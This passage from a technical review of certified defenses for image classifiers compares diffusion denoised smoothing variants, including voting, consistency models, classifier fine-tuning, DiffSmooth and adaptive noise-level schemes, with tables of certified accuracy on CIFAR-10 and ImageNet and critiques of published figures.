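The rerun is better than the published one-shot results, by nine points at radius 1.5, which is too much for chance. The test images or the implementation must have been more favorable, so the rerun is the right baseline for DensePure. DensePure's raw figures beat those of Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier at every radius in common, and at 3.0 they beat DRT's 23.4%. But adding DensePure's gain over the rerun to the published one-shot results gives about 75%, 62%, 46%, 41% and 20%. These estimates are close to Jang and colleagues' results from radius 1.0 to 2.0, and below DRT at 3.0.

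On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the rerun is below the published result. At radius 0.5 it certifies 56.2%, whereas Carlini and colleagues had certified 63.0% with the same models on all 10,000 test images. DensePure certifies 64.6%, about eight points above the rerun but less than two above the published figure. At radii 0.75 and 1.0, it is about five points above the published results.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of votes and steps. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, more votes raised certified accuracy, but the gains nearly stopped at 40 votes. More steps per run also helped with voting but lowered certified accuracy without it. The drop surprised Xiao and colleagues, who suspect that extra steps add randomness and make an image more likely to land in the wrong class. In the two-number example, too, a random pick certifies less than the deterministic path, even though both end on a genuine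 image.

Convolutional networks gain more than transformers from the vote. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, DensePure raised a Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 66% to 77%, while the ViT gained about three points. At radius 0.75, a Wide-ResNet gained 13 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Wide-ResNet figures are all whole numbers, which suggests a test set of only 100 images, but they agree with the deterministic sampler's results. With just ten votes and two steps per vote, DensePure still beat one-shot denoising on ImageNet at all three noise levels, for both a Wide ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152.

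Voting over too few reconstructions can give lower certified accuracy than one-shot denoising at large radii. In the rerun by Lei and colleagues, a vote over five reconstructions, with five denoising steps each, reached 64.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 61.0% for one-shot denoising. At radius 1.0 it reached 38.4%, compared with 41.4%, and it stayed behind at every larger radius. The experiment used a weaker classifier and fewer steps than DensePure's main setting, so it doesn't contradict DensePure's results with 40 votes.

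Before running a full vote, it helps to draw 40 reconstructions for each of a few hundred noisy copies and record how often the right label gets the most votes. If the vote is right more often than one-shot denoising on the same copies, voting will raise the average pA.

### Consistency models as one-step denoisers

Following the deterministic path produces a finished picture without a vote, but it takes many network calls. A consistency model needs only one. In training, an ordinary diffusion model supplies the paths, and a second network learns to return the same clean image from any point along a given path. Li and colleagues used such a network as the denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, picking the training timestep closest to σ.

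They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a ViT and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. In the table, "DDPM" is the diffusion model from the 2022 experiments, and "EDM" is a newer one used to train the consistency model. Entries are certified accuracies in percent.

| Denoiser | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, one-shot | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| EDM, one-shot | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
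| EDM, deterministic multi-step | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model, one call | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

The consistency model's certified accuracy is within a point of the multi-step sampler's at every radius. Li and colleagues emphasize an average gain of five points over one-shot DDPM, much of which comes from the newer diffusion model, EDM. At radius 0.5, moving from DDPM to EDM adds 3.2 points, replacing one-shot EDM with the consistency model adds 1.0, and fine-tuning adds 2.6. With a ViT, finished pictures alone therefore add one or two points of certified accuracy, in line with the ViT's small gain from the 35-call sampler.

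The fine-tuning deals with a weakness of the deterministic path, which guarantees that the outputs, taken together, look like natural images, but not that each one resembles its own original. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of an output lying farther than r from its original is at most the average distance divided by r. This is Markov's inequality, which holds for any denoiser, so it can't be used to tell which denoiser is better. They also measured a smaller average distance for the consistency model than for one-shot DDPM. An ideal one-shot denoiser has the smallest mean squared error of any denoiser, so that result probably reflects the better network behind the consistency model.

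To keep outputs close to their originals, they fine-tuned the consistency model to reduce LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from the internal features of a trained network. Fine-tuning on pixel distances instead did not help. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 59.8% without fine-tuning, 59.8% with squared differences and 59.6% with absolute differences. One reason may be that the average of the plausible images minimizes squared error, so this loss moves the network's outputs back towards the blurry one-shot estimate. Squared error also worsened FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real ones, where lower is better. At σ = 0.25, FID rose from 60 to 102 with squared error and fell to 21 with LPIPS.

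Fine-tuning also worked better when σ was drawn only from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the levels used for certification, than when it was drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1 (62.4% versus 59.8% at radius 0.5). When training a diffusion model from scratch, by contrast, a wide range of levels helped.

None of these CIFAR-10 figures is clearly better than the 2022 results. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% at radius 0.5 with the unmodified ViT, 0.6 points more than the fine-tuned consistency model. They used all the test images and ten times as many noisy copies, and when Li and colleagues reran their method, it reached only 55.6%. The improvements within the table are more reliable than comparisons with the published figures, though differences of one or two points are small for 500 images.

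Lei and colleagues' rRCM applies the same idea to a classifier's internal representations, without producing an image. It trains on pairs made by adding the same noise to an image at two strengths. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it certified 61.4% at radius 0.5, compared with 55.0% in their rerun of one-shot denoising. The gain was less than one point at radius 0.75 and about two points at 1.0. Unlike a consistency model, rRCM replaces the existing classifier.

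Evidence for consistency models on ImageNet is limited. Li and colleagues ran certification on only 100 images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Standard accuracy rose from 53% with one-shot DDPM to 61% with the consistency model and 69% after fine-tuning. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 15% to 19% and then 21%, a gain within sampling error. They found no public consistency model for 256 × 256 images and lacked the resources to train one. Defenders can still use the deterministic multi-step sampler at that size, since it needs only an ordinary diffusion model.

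## Fine-tuning to correct the errors that denoising leaves

Better samplers and consistency models bring denoised images closer to natural ones. A defender can also keep one-shot denoising and fine-tune the classifier on its outputs. Certification then still takes one diffusion call per noisy copy, but fine-tuning changes the pretrained classifier.

### Measuring the denoising shift

The denoising shift is the difference between denoised images and the clean images that the classifier saw in training. For one-shot denoising it has an exact form, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues derive in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Substituting xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z into the formula for the clean estimate gives

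x̂₀ = x + (√(1 − ᾱₜ)/√ᾱₜ) · (z − ẑ).

On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, denoising leaves each color value off by σ(z − ẑ), where σ is the noise level, z is the true noise and ẑ is the predicted noise. The same prediction error therefore distorts the image four times as much at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25.

Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the shift to this misestimate of the noise. Longer training of the diffusion model would not fully remove the error, because even an ideal model returns the average of all the plausible originals, which differs from the actual original.

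Comparing the classifier's accuracy on a few hundred clean images with its accuracy on one denoised copy of each, at every σ of interest, shows the shift. Carlini and colleagues report these accuracies for their two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The Wide-ResNet is 95.2% accurate on clean images and loses 14 percentage points on denoised images at σ = 0.25, 31 at σ = 0.5 and 59 at σ = 1.0. The ViT is 97.9% accurate on clean images and loses 13, 26 and 47 points at the same noise levels.

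Fine-tuning cannot reverse all of this drop, because heavy noise can erase the details that separate two classes. In other denoised images the object is still there, but the classifier gets it wrong because the image differs from those it was trained on. Fine-tuning can correct these errors. Results from the deterministic sampler give a rough estimate of how common they are. The sampler works from the same noisy image and so adds no information, yet it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy at σ = 1.0 by 18 points. If the two denoising networks were equally good, at least 18 of the 59 lost points came from such errors.

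Image distances are a poor substitute for this test because they don't show which images the classifier gets wrong. Hedayatnia and colleagues denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that both the pixel distance and LPIPS from the originals grow with σ.

### Training on denoised images

Carlini and colleagues took the simplest route. They added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, denoised them, and trained the classifier further on the results with the correct labels. The loss is

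L_CE = average of ℓ_CE( F(D(x + σz)), y ).

Salman and colleagues' stability loss has a similar form, but its target is the classifier's label for the clean image, and it trains the denoiser. Here the denoiser stays frozen and the classifier is trained, so no gradient has to pass through the diffusion model.

This loss is computed on one denoised copy at a time, while the smoothed classifier combines many. Hedayatnia and colleagues connect the two with Jensen's inequality. If F_y is the probability of the correct label, the average of −log F_y over the noisy copies is at least −log of the average F_y. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of a classifier that averages probabilities over the copies. The argument explains the gain but does not guarantee it, because CERTIFY counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities.

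The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, at the best σ for each radius.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning raises the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy by six to ten points and the ViT's by about three. Before fine-tuning, the ViT led by five to seven points at every radius. Afterward, it leads by two or three points at small radii and trails by about one at large radii. The Wide-ResNet could therefore learn most of the ViT's tolerance for denoised images from CIFAR-10 alone.

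Fine-tuning helps most at high noise. With σ = 1.0, it raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 13.6% to 29.9%, though σ = 0.5 is still better at that radius. It also raised standard accuracy, for example from 65.8% to 74.5% for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 0.5. Training for robustness usually lowers standard accuracy, but here fine-tuning recovered accuracy that the smoothed classifier had been losing to the distribution shift.

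### Training on the noise that misleads the classifier most

Random noise produces mostly ordinary denoising errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that the classifier should also practice on extreme ones, so they look for the noise that hurts it most. Their objective is to choose classifier weights that minimize

average over (x, y) of max over z of −log F_y( x̂₀(z) ),

where x̂₀(z) is the image that one-shot denoising returns when the added noise is z. Nobody can compute the maximum over all z, so they search near a random starting point:

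1. Draw z, add it to the image at the chosen σ, and denoise in one step.
2. Compute the classification loss and its gradient with respect to z, passing back through both the classifier and the diffusion model.
3. Move every entry of z by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. The step is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise itself.
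4. Denoise again with the altered noise and train the classifier on the result.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 makes the noise more misleading. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more repetitions tended to lower certified accuracy at small radii and raise it at large ones. The experiments on the other two datasets used a single repetition to save time. Even with one repetition, each training image needs two calls to the diffusion model and one backward pass through it, while plain fine-tuning needs one call.

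The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, in percent.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on misleading noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Plain fine-tuning produces most of the gain, including 20 of the 24 points at radius 1.0. The adversarial search adds four to six points at radii of 0.5 and above, and nothing at 0.25. With 500 test images, gains of four to six points are plausible but not certain.

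The second row's 42.8% at radius 1.0 is surprisingly high, six points above what Carlini and colleagues got by fine-tuning a larger and more accurate Wide-ResNet with the same loss. Differences in training length or test images could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a fine-tuning result from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

On ImageNet the classifier was BEiT-v2 base, with 87 million parameters. Plain fine-tuning raised certified accuracy by five to nine points, and adversarial training with misleading noise added another one to seven. These figures come from only 100 images. At σ = 1.0 and radius 0.5, however, the adversarially trained classifier reached 60%, against 62% for the plainly fine-tuned one.

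Hedayatnia and colleagues also claim records for the average certified radius. They define it to count a misclassified image as zero, but their figures can't follow that definition. For the unchanged ResNet-110 at σ = 0.25 they list 0.524, while the certified accuracies in the same row allow at most about 0.48. The figures fit an average over correctly classified images only, which makes them look better than figures computed the standard way.

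### Leaving out images that denoising has ruined

At high noise, the diffusion model can turn a cat into something that looks like a dog, and plain fine-tuning still trains the classifier to call it a cat. Jang and colleagues try to avoid training on such images with a method they call FT-CADIS.

The method makes M denoised copies of each training image, with M = 4 on CIFAR-10 and M = 2 on ImageNet. It keeps the copies that the classifier labels correctly and treats the others as ruined. The first part of the loss, L_SCE, is the cross-entropy on the kept copies alone. If the classifier mislabels every copy, the method keeps the one with the highest score for the correct label, because otherwise training stalls at the start.

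The second part, L_MAdv, applies only to images for which all M denoised copies are kept. It perturbs each copy within a small ℓ2 distance, 0.25 by default, to move the classifier's prediction as far as possible from the average prediction over the copies, and penalizes the largest of these shifts. The full objective is L_SCE + λ · L_MAdv. A larger λ improves robustness at large radii but lowers standard accuracy.

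The filter treats every misclassified copy as ruined, including copies that still show the right object but look unfamiliar. The classifier most needs to learn from these copies. Jang and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the selection at every training step, so excluded copies can return as the classifier improves. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 40.3% with repeated selection and 36.2% with the selection fixed at the start.

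Their comparison of different versions shows how much each part contributes. The entries are certified accuracies, in percent, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0.

| Training loss | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| All copies, plus L_MAdv | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Kept copies, plus L_MAdv | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| Kept copies, plus L_MAdv on every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

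The adversarial term brings most of the improvement at large radii. Filtering the copies adds one or two points there but lowers standard accuracy by four. Without the restriction on the adversarial term, training collapses and accuracy is about 10% at every radius, because the classifier gives nearly every image the same label.

Hedayatnia and colleagues train adversarially on every image and see no such collapse. Their attack is milder because it changes the noise once, before denoising. Jang and colleagues attack the denoised image directly, in four steps on CIFAR-10, and take the worst of four copies.

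FT-CADIS certified 80.3% of the full CIFAR-10 test set at radius 0.25, 54.5% at 0.75 and 39.9% at 1.0, using the same diffusion model and pretrained ViT architecture as in 2022. These figures are one, six and four points higher than those for plain fine-tuning. At radius 1.5, FT-CADIS certified 23.5%, still below the 30.4% certified by the best network trained on noise.

For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues limited the changed parameters to 1% by using LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices. Their gain over the frozen BEiT was negligible at radius 0.5, so there is little reason to fine-tune a strong transformer if only small radii are needed.

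### DiffSmooth: a noise-trained classifier behind the denoiser

A defender may already have a classifier trained on noisy images. Placing it behind a denoiser seems natural, but it works badly, since the classifier expects noise and the denoiser has just removed it. *DiffSmooth* describes a way to put a little noise back:

1. Make a noisy copy of the image at level σ and denoise it in one step.
2. Add m fresh samples of weaker noise, with standard deviation σ′ ≤ σ, to the denoised image. The main experiments use m = 21.
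3. Run a classifier trained at noise level σ′ on the m results, average its class probabilities, and take the top label.
4. Pass this label to CERTIFY as one vote.

The weak noise is part of the base classifier's randomness, so the certificate still holds with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Averaging over this noise also makes the predicted label more stable. To compensate for the blur of denoised images, the experiments set the weak noise slightly above the training level, by 0.01 or 0.02 on ImageNet. This replaces fine-tuning on denoised images, which DiffSmooth describes as too computationally demanding on ImageNet.

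*DiffSmooth* includes a bound on how far the full random reverse process can end from the original. If y is the input to the reverse process and x the original, then with probability at least 1 − η

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖y − x‖₂ + σ · √(d + 2√(d log(1/η)) + 2 log(1/η)) + τC.

Here σ is on the model's pixel scale, d is the number of color values, τ = ½ log(1 + σ²), and C limits the slope of the log density of noisy images. The factor σ appears in the paper as √(e^(2τ) − 1), which equals σ.

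The bound is too loose to support the method. Its first term is the distance from the input to the original, so a denoiser that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The second term is at least σ√d, roughly the full length of the smoothing noise. A second theorem covers the one-shot estimate that DiffSmooth uses. It bounds the distance from that estimate to the average of the possible reconstructions by a multiple of the training loss at that timestep, but that average can be far from the original.

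The experiments are more convincing. The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, of BEiT large on ImageNet. The first row repeats the 2022 result. For the last three rows, *DiffSmooth* used a BEiT fine-tuned on images with Gaussian noise.

| System | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BEiT behind the denoiser | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
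| Noise-trained BEiT, no denoiser | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| Noise-trained BEiT behind the denoiser | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

The first two rows compare noise training and denoising with the same architecture and large-scale pretraining, a comparison that was missing in 2022. The two methods are about equal up to radius 1.5, and noise training does better at larger radii. The large lead of diffusion denoised smoothing over earlier ImageNet results therefore came mainly from the classifier. The remaining advantage of denoising is that the classifier needs no training.

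DiffSmooth scores 6 to 15 points higher than the noise-trained BEiT without a denoiser, so the two techniques complement each other. The weak noise is useful only after denoising. Adding it directly to noisy images, at σ = 0.5 and σ′ = 0.25, lowered a ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%.

The abstract of *DiffSmooth* reports a rise from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5, but the paper's results table includes a baseline of 38.4%, which makes the gain 14.6 points. The figures come from 500 test images, half as many as in the first row.

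Extra classifier calls take little time compared with diffusion calls. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising m from 1 to 21 increased the time to certify one image from 564 to 776 seconds. DiffSmooth also beat the frozen pipeline when it used 2,000 noisy copies and m = 5, which requires the same 10,000 classifier calls but a fifth of the diffusion calls. Its certified accuracy was 75.6% at radius 0.5, but only 40.1% at radius 1.5. With 2,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 is about 1.35, so only the less accurate σ = 1.0 system could certify images at radius 1.5.

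### What the defender gives up

Fine-tuning a classifier produces a new model, so an owner who has tested and approved the original must repeat that work and run CERTIFY again. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned system is no longer strictly off-the-shelf.

A diffusion model handles every noise level without extra training, and fine-tuning also removes some of that convenience. Jang and colleagues tune a separate classifier for each σ. LoRA reduces the storage needed, since the owner can keep one copy of the original classifier and store 0.9 million extra parameters per noise level. Tuning the diffusion model instead would leave the classifier unchanged, but the diffusion model has 552 million parameters.

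Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of computation, roughly as much as one evaluation of the finished system, and is done only once. Five passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with two noisy copies of each, as in FT-CADIS, take 12.8 million denoising calls per noise level. Certifying 1,000 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of each takes about 10 million.

Access to the classifier's weights also makes it possible to certify without a denoiser. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses a pretrained network's internal representations for certification, and reports that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines on ImageNet. It compares accuracy against baselines from a 2023 survey, so it is unclear how the method compares with fine-tuned pipelines.

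None of these methods works on a hosted model that returns only labels or scores. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest research on methods that do not need the model's parameters, such as prompt-tuning, which adjusts the model's input. For now, users of such a model can change only the denoising before the classifier and the voting after it.

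## Choosing the noise level

Even users of a hosted model can change the noise level σ, because one diffusion model handles every σ without further training. With 10,000 samples, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 increases the largest certifiable radius from 0.80 to 3.20, but in the 2022 ImageNet experiments it also lowered standard accuracy from 82.8% to 60.0%.

### Why the best entry at each radius does not describe one classifier

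The best results at different radii often come from different values of σ, so one deployed system can rarely match them all. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) decline to compare their method with a list of these results, because using such a list requires knowing the right σ in advance.

Images also differ in how much noise they tolerate. For every CIFAR-10 training image, Jeong and Shin measured the lowest σ at which the correct label loses its majority. For ships, the correct label kept its majority up to much higher noise than for most classes, possibly because of the sea around them. Picking σ separately for each image could therefore work better than any fixed σ, if the certificates were valid.

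### Why σ cannot simply depend on the image

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts σ for each image to maximize the certified radius. The standard proof does not cover this, because it compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of the attacked image x + δ and requires the same σ for both. When σ depends on the image, x + δ may get a different σ, so the certificate at x does not guarantee the label at x + δ.

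Suppose a system tries several noise levels and reports the label with the largest certified radius. If σ = 1.0 gives an image the label "cat" with radius 0.60 and σ = 0.25 gives "dog" with radius 0.50, the system reports "cat" with radius 0.60. An attacker who moves the image by 0.1 can lower the first radius to 0.50 and raise the second to 0.60, so that the system returns "dog". The reported certificate was therefore false, even though each radius was valid for its own σ.

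A valid certificate for this rule uses each label's margin, σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the label's probability at noise level σ. The margin is positive when the label has a majority, and it changes by at most ‖δ‖₂ when the image moves by δ. Jeong and Shin prove that the safe radius is half the difference between the winning margin and the largest margin of any other label at any σ. In the example, the radius is (0.60 − 0.50)/2 = 0.05. The rule also requires evaluating every image at every noise level.

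*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how little σ may vary between images if the proof uses only the probability measured at x. In high dimensions, the length of the noise is almost exactly σ times the square root of the number of color values. The worst possible base classifier can therefore detect a change in σ from the length of the noise and change its answer. With pA = 0.999, no certificate is possible if σ at a second image, however close to x, is below 95.3% of σ at x on CIFAR-10, or below 99.4% on ImageNet.

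Súkeník and colleagues built a valid version within these limits. Their σ grows with the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, but its logarithm can change by at most 0.01 or 0.02 per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, this gave better certificates than a constant σ of 0.12 or 0.25, but generally worse ones than a constant σ of 0.5. Numerical instability prevented them from applying the method to ImageNet.

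Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the proof and repair it by adding a memory that stores each image with its label and certified region. If a later image conflicts with a stored one, the system changes the later image's label or shrinks its region. Their experiments never produced such a conflict. However, the answers depend on the order in which images arrive, so an attacker who submits a misclassified image first could make the system assign the wrong label to the region around it.

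A proof can work with several noise levels if it bounds the label probabilities at each of them. Using the same noise distribution for the clean and the attacked image is sufficient but not necessary, although *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) repeats the warning that it is required.

### Multi-scale smoothing

Jeong and Shin's cascade follows this second route. It uses a few fixed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

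1. Run the smoothed classifier at the highest σ.
2. If one label clearly has more than half the probability, return it and stop.
3. If clearly no label has a majority, repeat the test at the next lower σ.
4. If a test is inconclusive, or the lowest level also has no majority, abstain.

An attacker can change the answer in two ways. One is to take away the majority of the returned label at the level where the cascade stopped. The other is to give a wrong label a majority at a higher level, so that the cascade stops too early. Since margins change by at most ‖δ‖₂, the certified radius is the smaller of

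σₖΦ⁻¹(p) and the minimum of σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − qⱼ).

Here k is the level where the cascade stopped, and p is the lower bound for the returned label. The minimum runs over all higher levels j and all other labels, and qⱼ is an upper bound on that label's probability at level j. Suppose no label wins at σ = 1.0, where the upper bound for "dog" is 0.30, and "cat" wins at σ = 0.5 with a lower bound of 0.90. The term for "cat" is 0.64 and the term for "dog" is 0.52, so the radius is 0.52. If the upper bound for "dog" were 0.45, the radius would be 0.13.

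The lower bound is the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. The upper bounds come from Goodman intervals, which hold jointly for all the labels at one level, and the procedure divides α among the levels it has tested. Implementers should use the radius formula in the paper's main text, because the version in the appendix takes a minimum with zero, which would make every radius zero whenever the cascade goes below its first level.

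The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, using 10,000 noisy copies at each noise level. The classifier is a vision transformer with 85.2% accuracy on clean images.

| System | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
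| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Cascade of all three | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade of all three, fine-tuned diffusion model | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The two-level cascade has the most attractive results. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, it gains 9 points of standard accuracy and loses less than 1 point of certified accuracy at any radius. Adding σ = 1.0 extends the guarantee to radius 2.0, but lowers certified accuracy by 10 points at radius 0.5 and 12 points at radius 1.0.

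This happens because the cascade stops at the highest noise level with any majority. If 55% of the copies get the right label at σ = 1.0, the radius is only 0.13, although σ = 0.25 might have given 0.77. Raising the threshold above one half sends more images to the lower levels but shortens the radii. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.6 raised standard accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% and cut certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

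In their introduction, Jeong and Shin highlight a rise in standard accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%. The 30.6% baseline is unusually weak, since BEiT large behind the same diffusion model reached 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

### Fine-tuning the diffusion model for the cascade

The cascade cannot correct a wrong label that wins a majority at high noise, because it stops before reaching the lower levels. On CIFAR-10 at a fixed σ of 1.0, 43.8% of test images had no majority label and 7.6% had a wrong one. The three-level cascade reduced the share with no majority label to 5.0% but increased the share with a wrong one to 14.5%, since each extra level can also produce a wrong majority label.

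Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model. They want it to return consistent images when the original is recoverable and varied ones when it is not, so that wrong labels lose their majority. They add two terms to the usual diffusion loss:

- The Brier loss is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image and the correct label. It applies when the classifier is right or unsure, and skips confident mistakes.
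- The anti-consistency loss applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label. It leaves the prediction for one copy alone and flattens the prediction for the other, so that the copies disagree.

On ImageNet, this raised the three-level cascade's standard accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy by about one point at most radii. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37.4% to 40.5%, but standard accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.6% and the share of confident mistakes rose from 14.5% to 16.8%. Using the anti-consistency loss without the Brier loss reduced that share to 11.4% and gave the best standard accuracy (83.9%), but it lowered certified accuracy at large radii. The Brier loss therefore seems to produce most of the gain in robustness, by making correct majorities stronger.

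Fine-tuning the diffusion model is about as effective as fine-tuning the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a fixed σ of 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.6% with neither model fine-tuned, 53.3% with only the diffusion model fine-tuned, 52.7% with only the classifier fine-tuned, and 53.5% with both. One fine-tuned diffusion model works for all noise levels and leaves the approved classifier unchanged. On ImageNet, the training took about four days on eight V100 GPUs.

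Jeong and Shin also present the method as suitable for black-box classifiers. But both losses need gradients through the classifier, so a customer using a hosted model would have to train against a surrogate classifier.

### Dual randomized smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* instead keeps σ constant around each image. Its theorem covers any rule that picks a σ for each image. If the rule picks the same σ everywhere within distance R₁ of x, and the classifier smoothed with that σ has certified radius R₂ at x, then the predicted label is constant within the smaller of R₁ and R₂. Because σ doesn't change in that region, the standard argument applies and the method avoids Súkeník and colleagues' limits.

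Picking σ from a short list is itself a classification problem, so randomized smoothing can certify the choice:

1. Add noise to the image at the highest level on the list, denoise each copy in one step, and let a small network vote for one of the listed σ values. CERTIFY returns the winning σ and the radius R₁.
2. Run ordinary diffusion denoised smoothing at that σ, which gives the label and R₂.
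3. Report the label with the smaller radius, or abstain if either stage abstains.

Each stage uses a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. With 100,000 samples, σ = 1.0 and 80% of votes for one label, this stricter bound reduces the certified radius only from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

To train the small network, the defender certifies each training image at every listed σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and records the radii. The training target weights each σ in proportion to the exponential of its radius, so a wrong choice matters less when the radii are similar. An extra loss term encourages stable votes across noisy copies, which enlarges R₁. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the classifier on images denoised at the chosen levels.

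The tables compare certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per stage. Of the two adaptive methods, multi-scale smoothing fine-tunes the diffusion model and dual smoothing fine-tunes the classifier. The fixed-σ systems are unmodified. The ImageNet systems use BEiT large and choose between σ = 0.5 and 1.0.

| ImageNet | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
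| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multi-scale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The CIFAR-10 systems choose among 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multi-scale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
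| Dual | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Dual smoothing beats multi-scale smoothing at medium radii, by three to seven percentage points on ImageNet, which the dual smoothing paper reports as relative gains of 9% to 17%. But at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, multi-scale smoothing is eight points ahead.

With σ fixed at 0.5, the unmodified system does better than dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.5 on ImageNet and up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10. Dual smoothing can certify some images beyond that system's ceiling of 1.60, but it loses about four points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet. Without fine-tuning the classifier, it loses 10 to 12 points at those radii.

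Adding σ = 0.75 to the list of noise levels lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 41% to 35%, probably because the small network chooses less reliably when there are more options. The theorem allows a different classifier at each σ, so dual smoothing could choose among classifiers fine-tuned for single noise levels, such as those of Jang and colleagues.

Training the CIFAR-10 system took about 20 GPU-hours, whereas on ImageNet, certifying the training images alone took about 5,400 GPU-hours (128 GPUs for 42 hours). On CIFAR-10, using a random 20% of the training images worked almost as well, which suggests a way to reduce the compute needed for ImageNet.

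### Adaptive diffusion denoised smoothing

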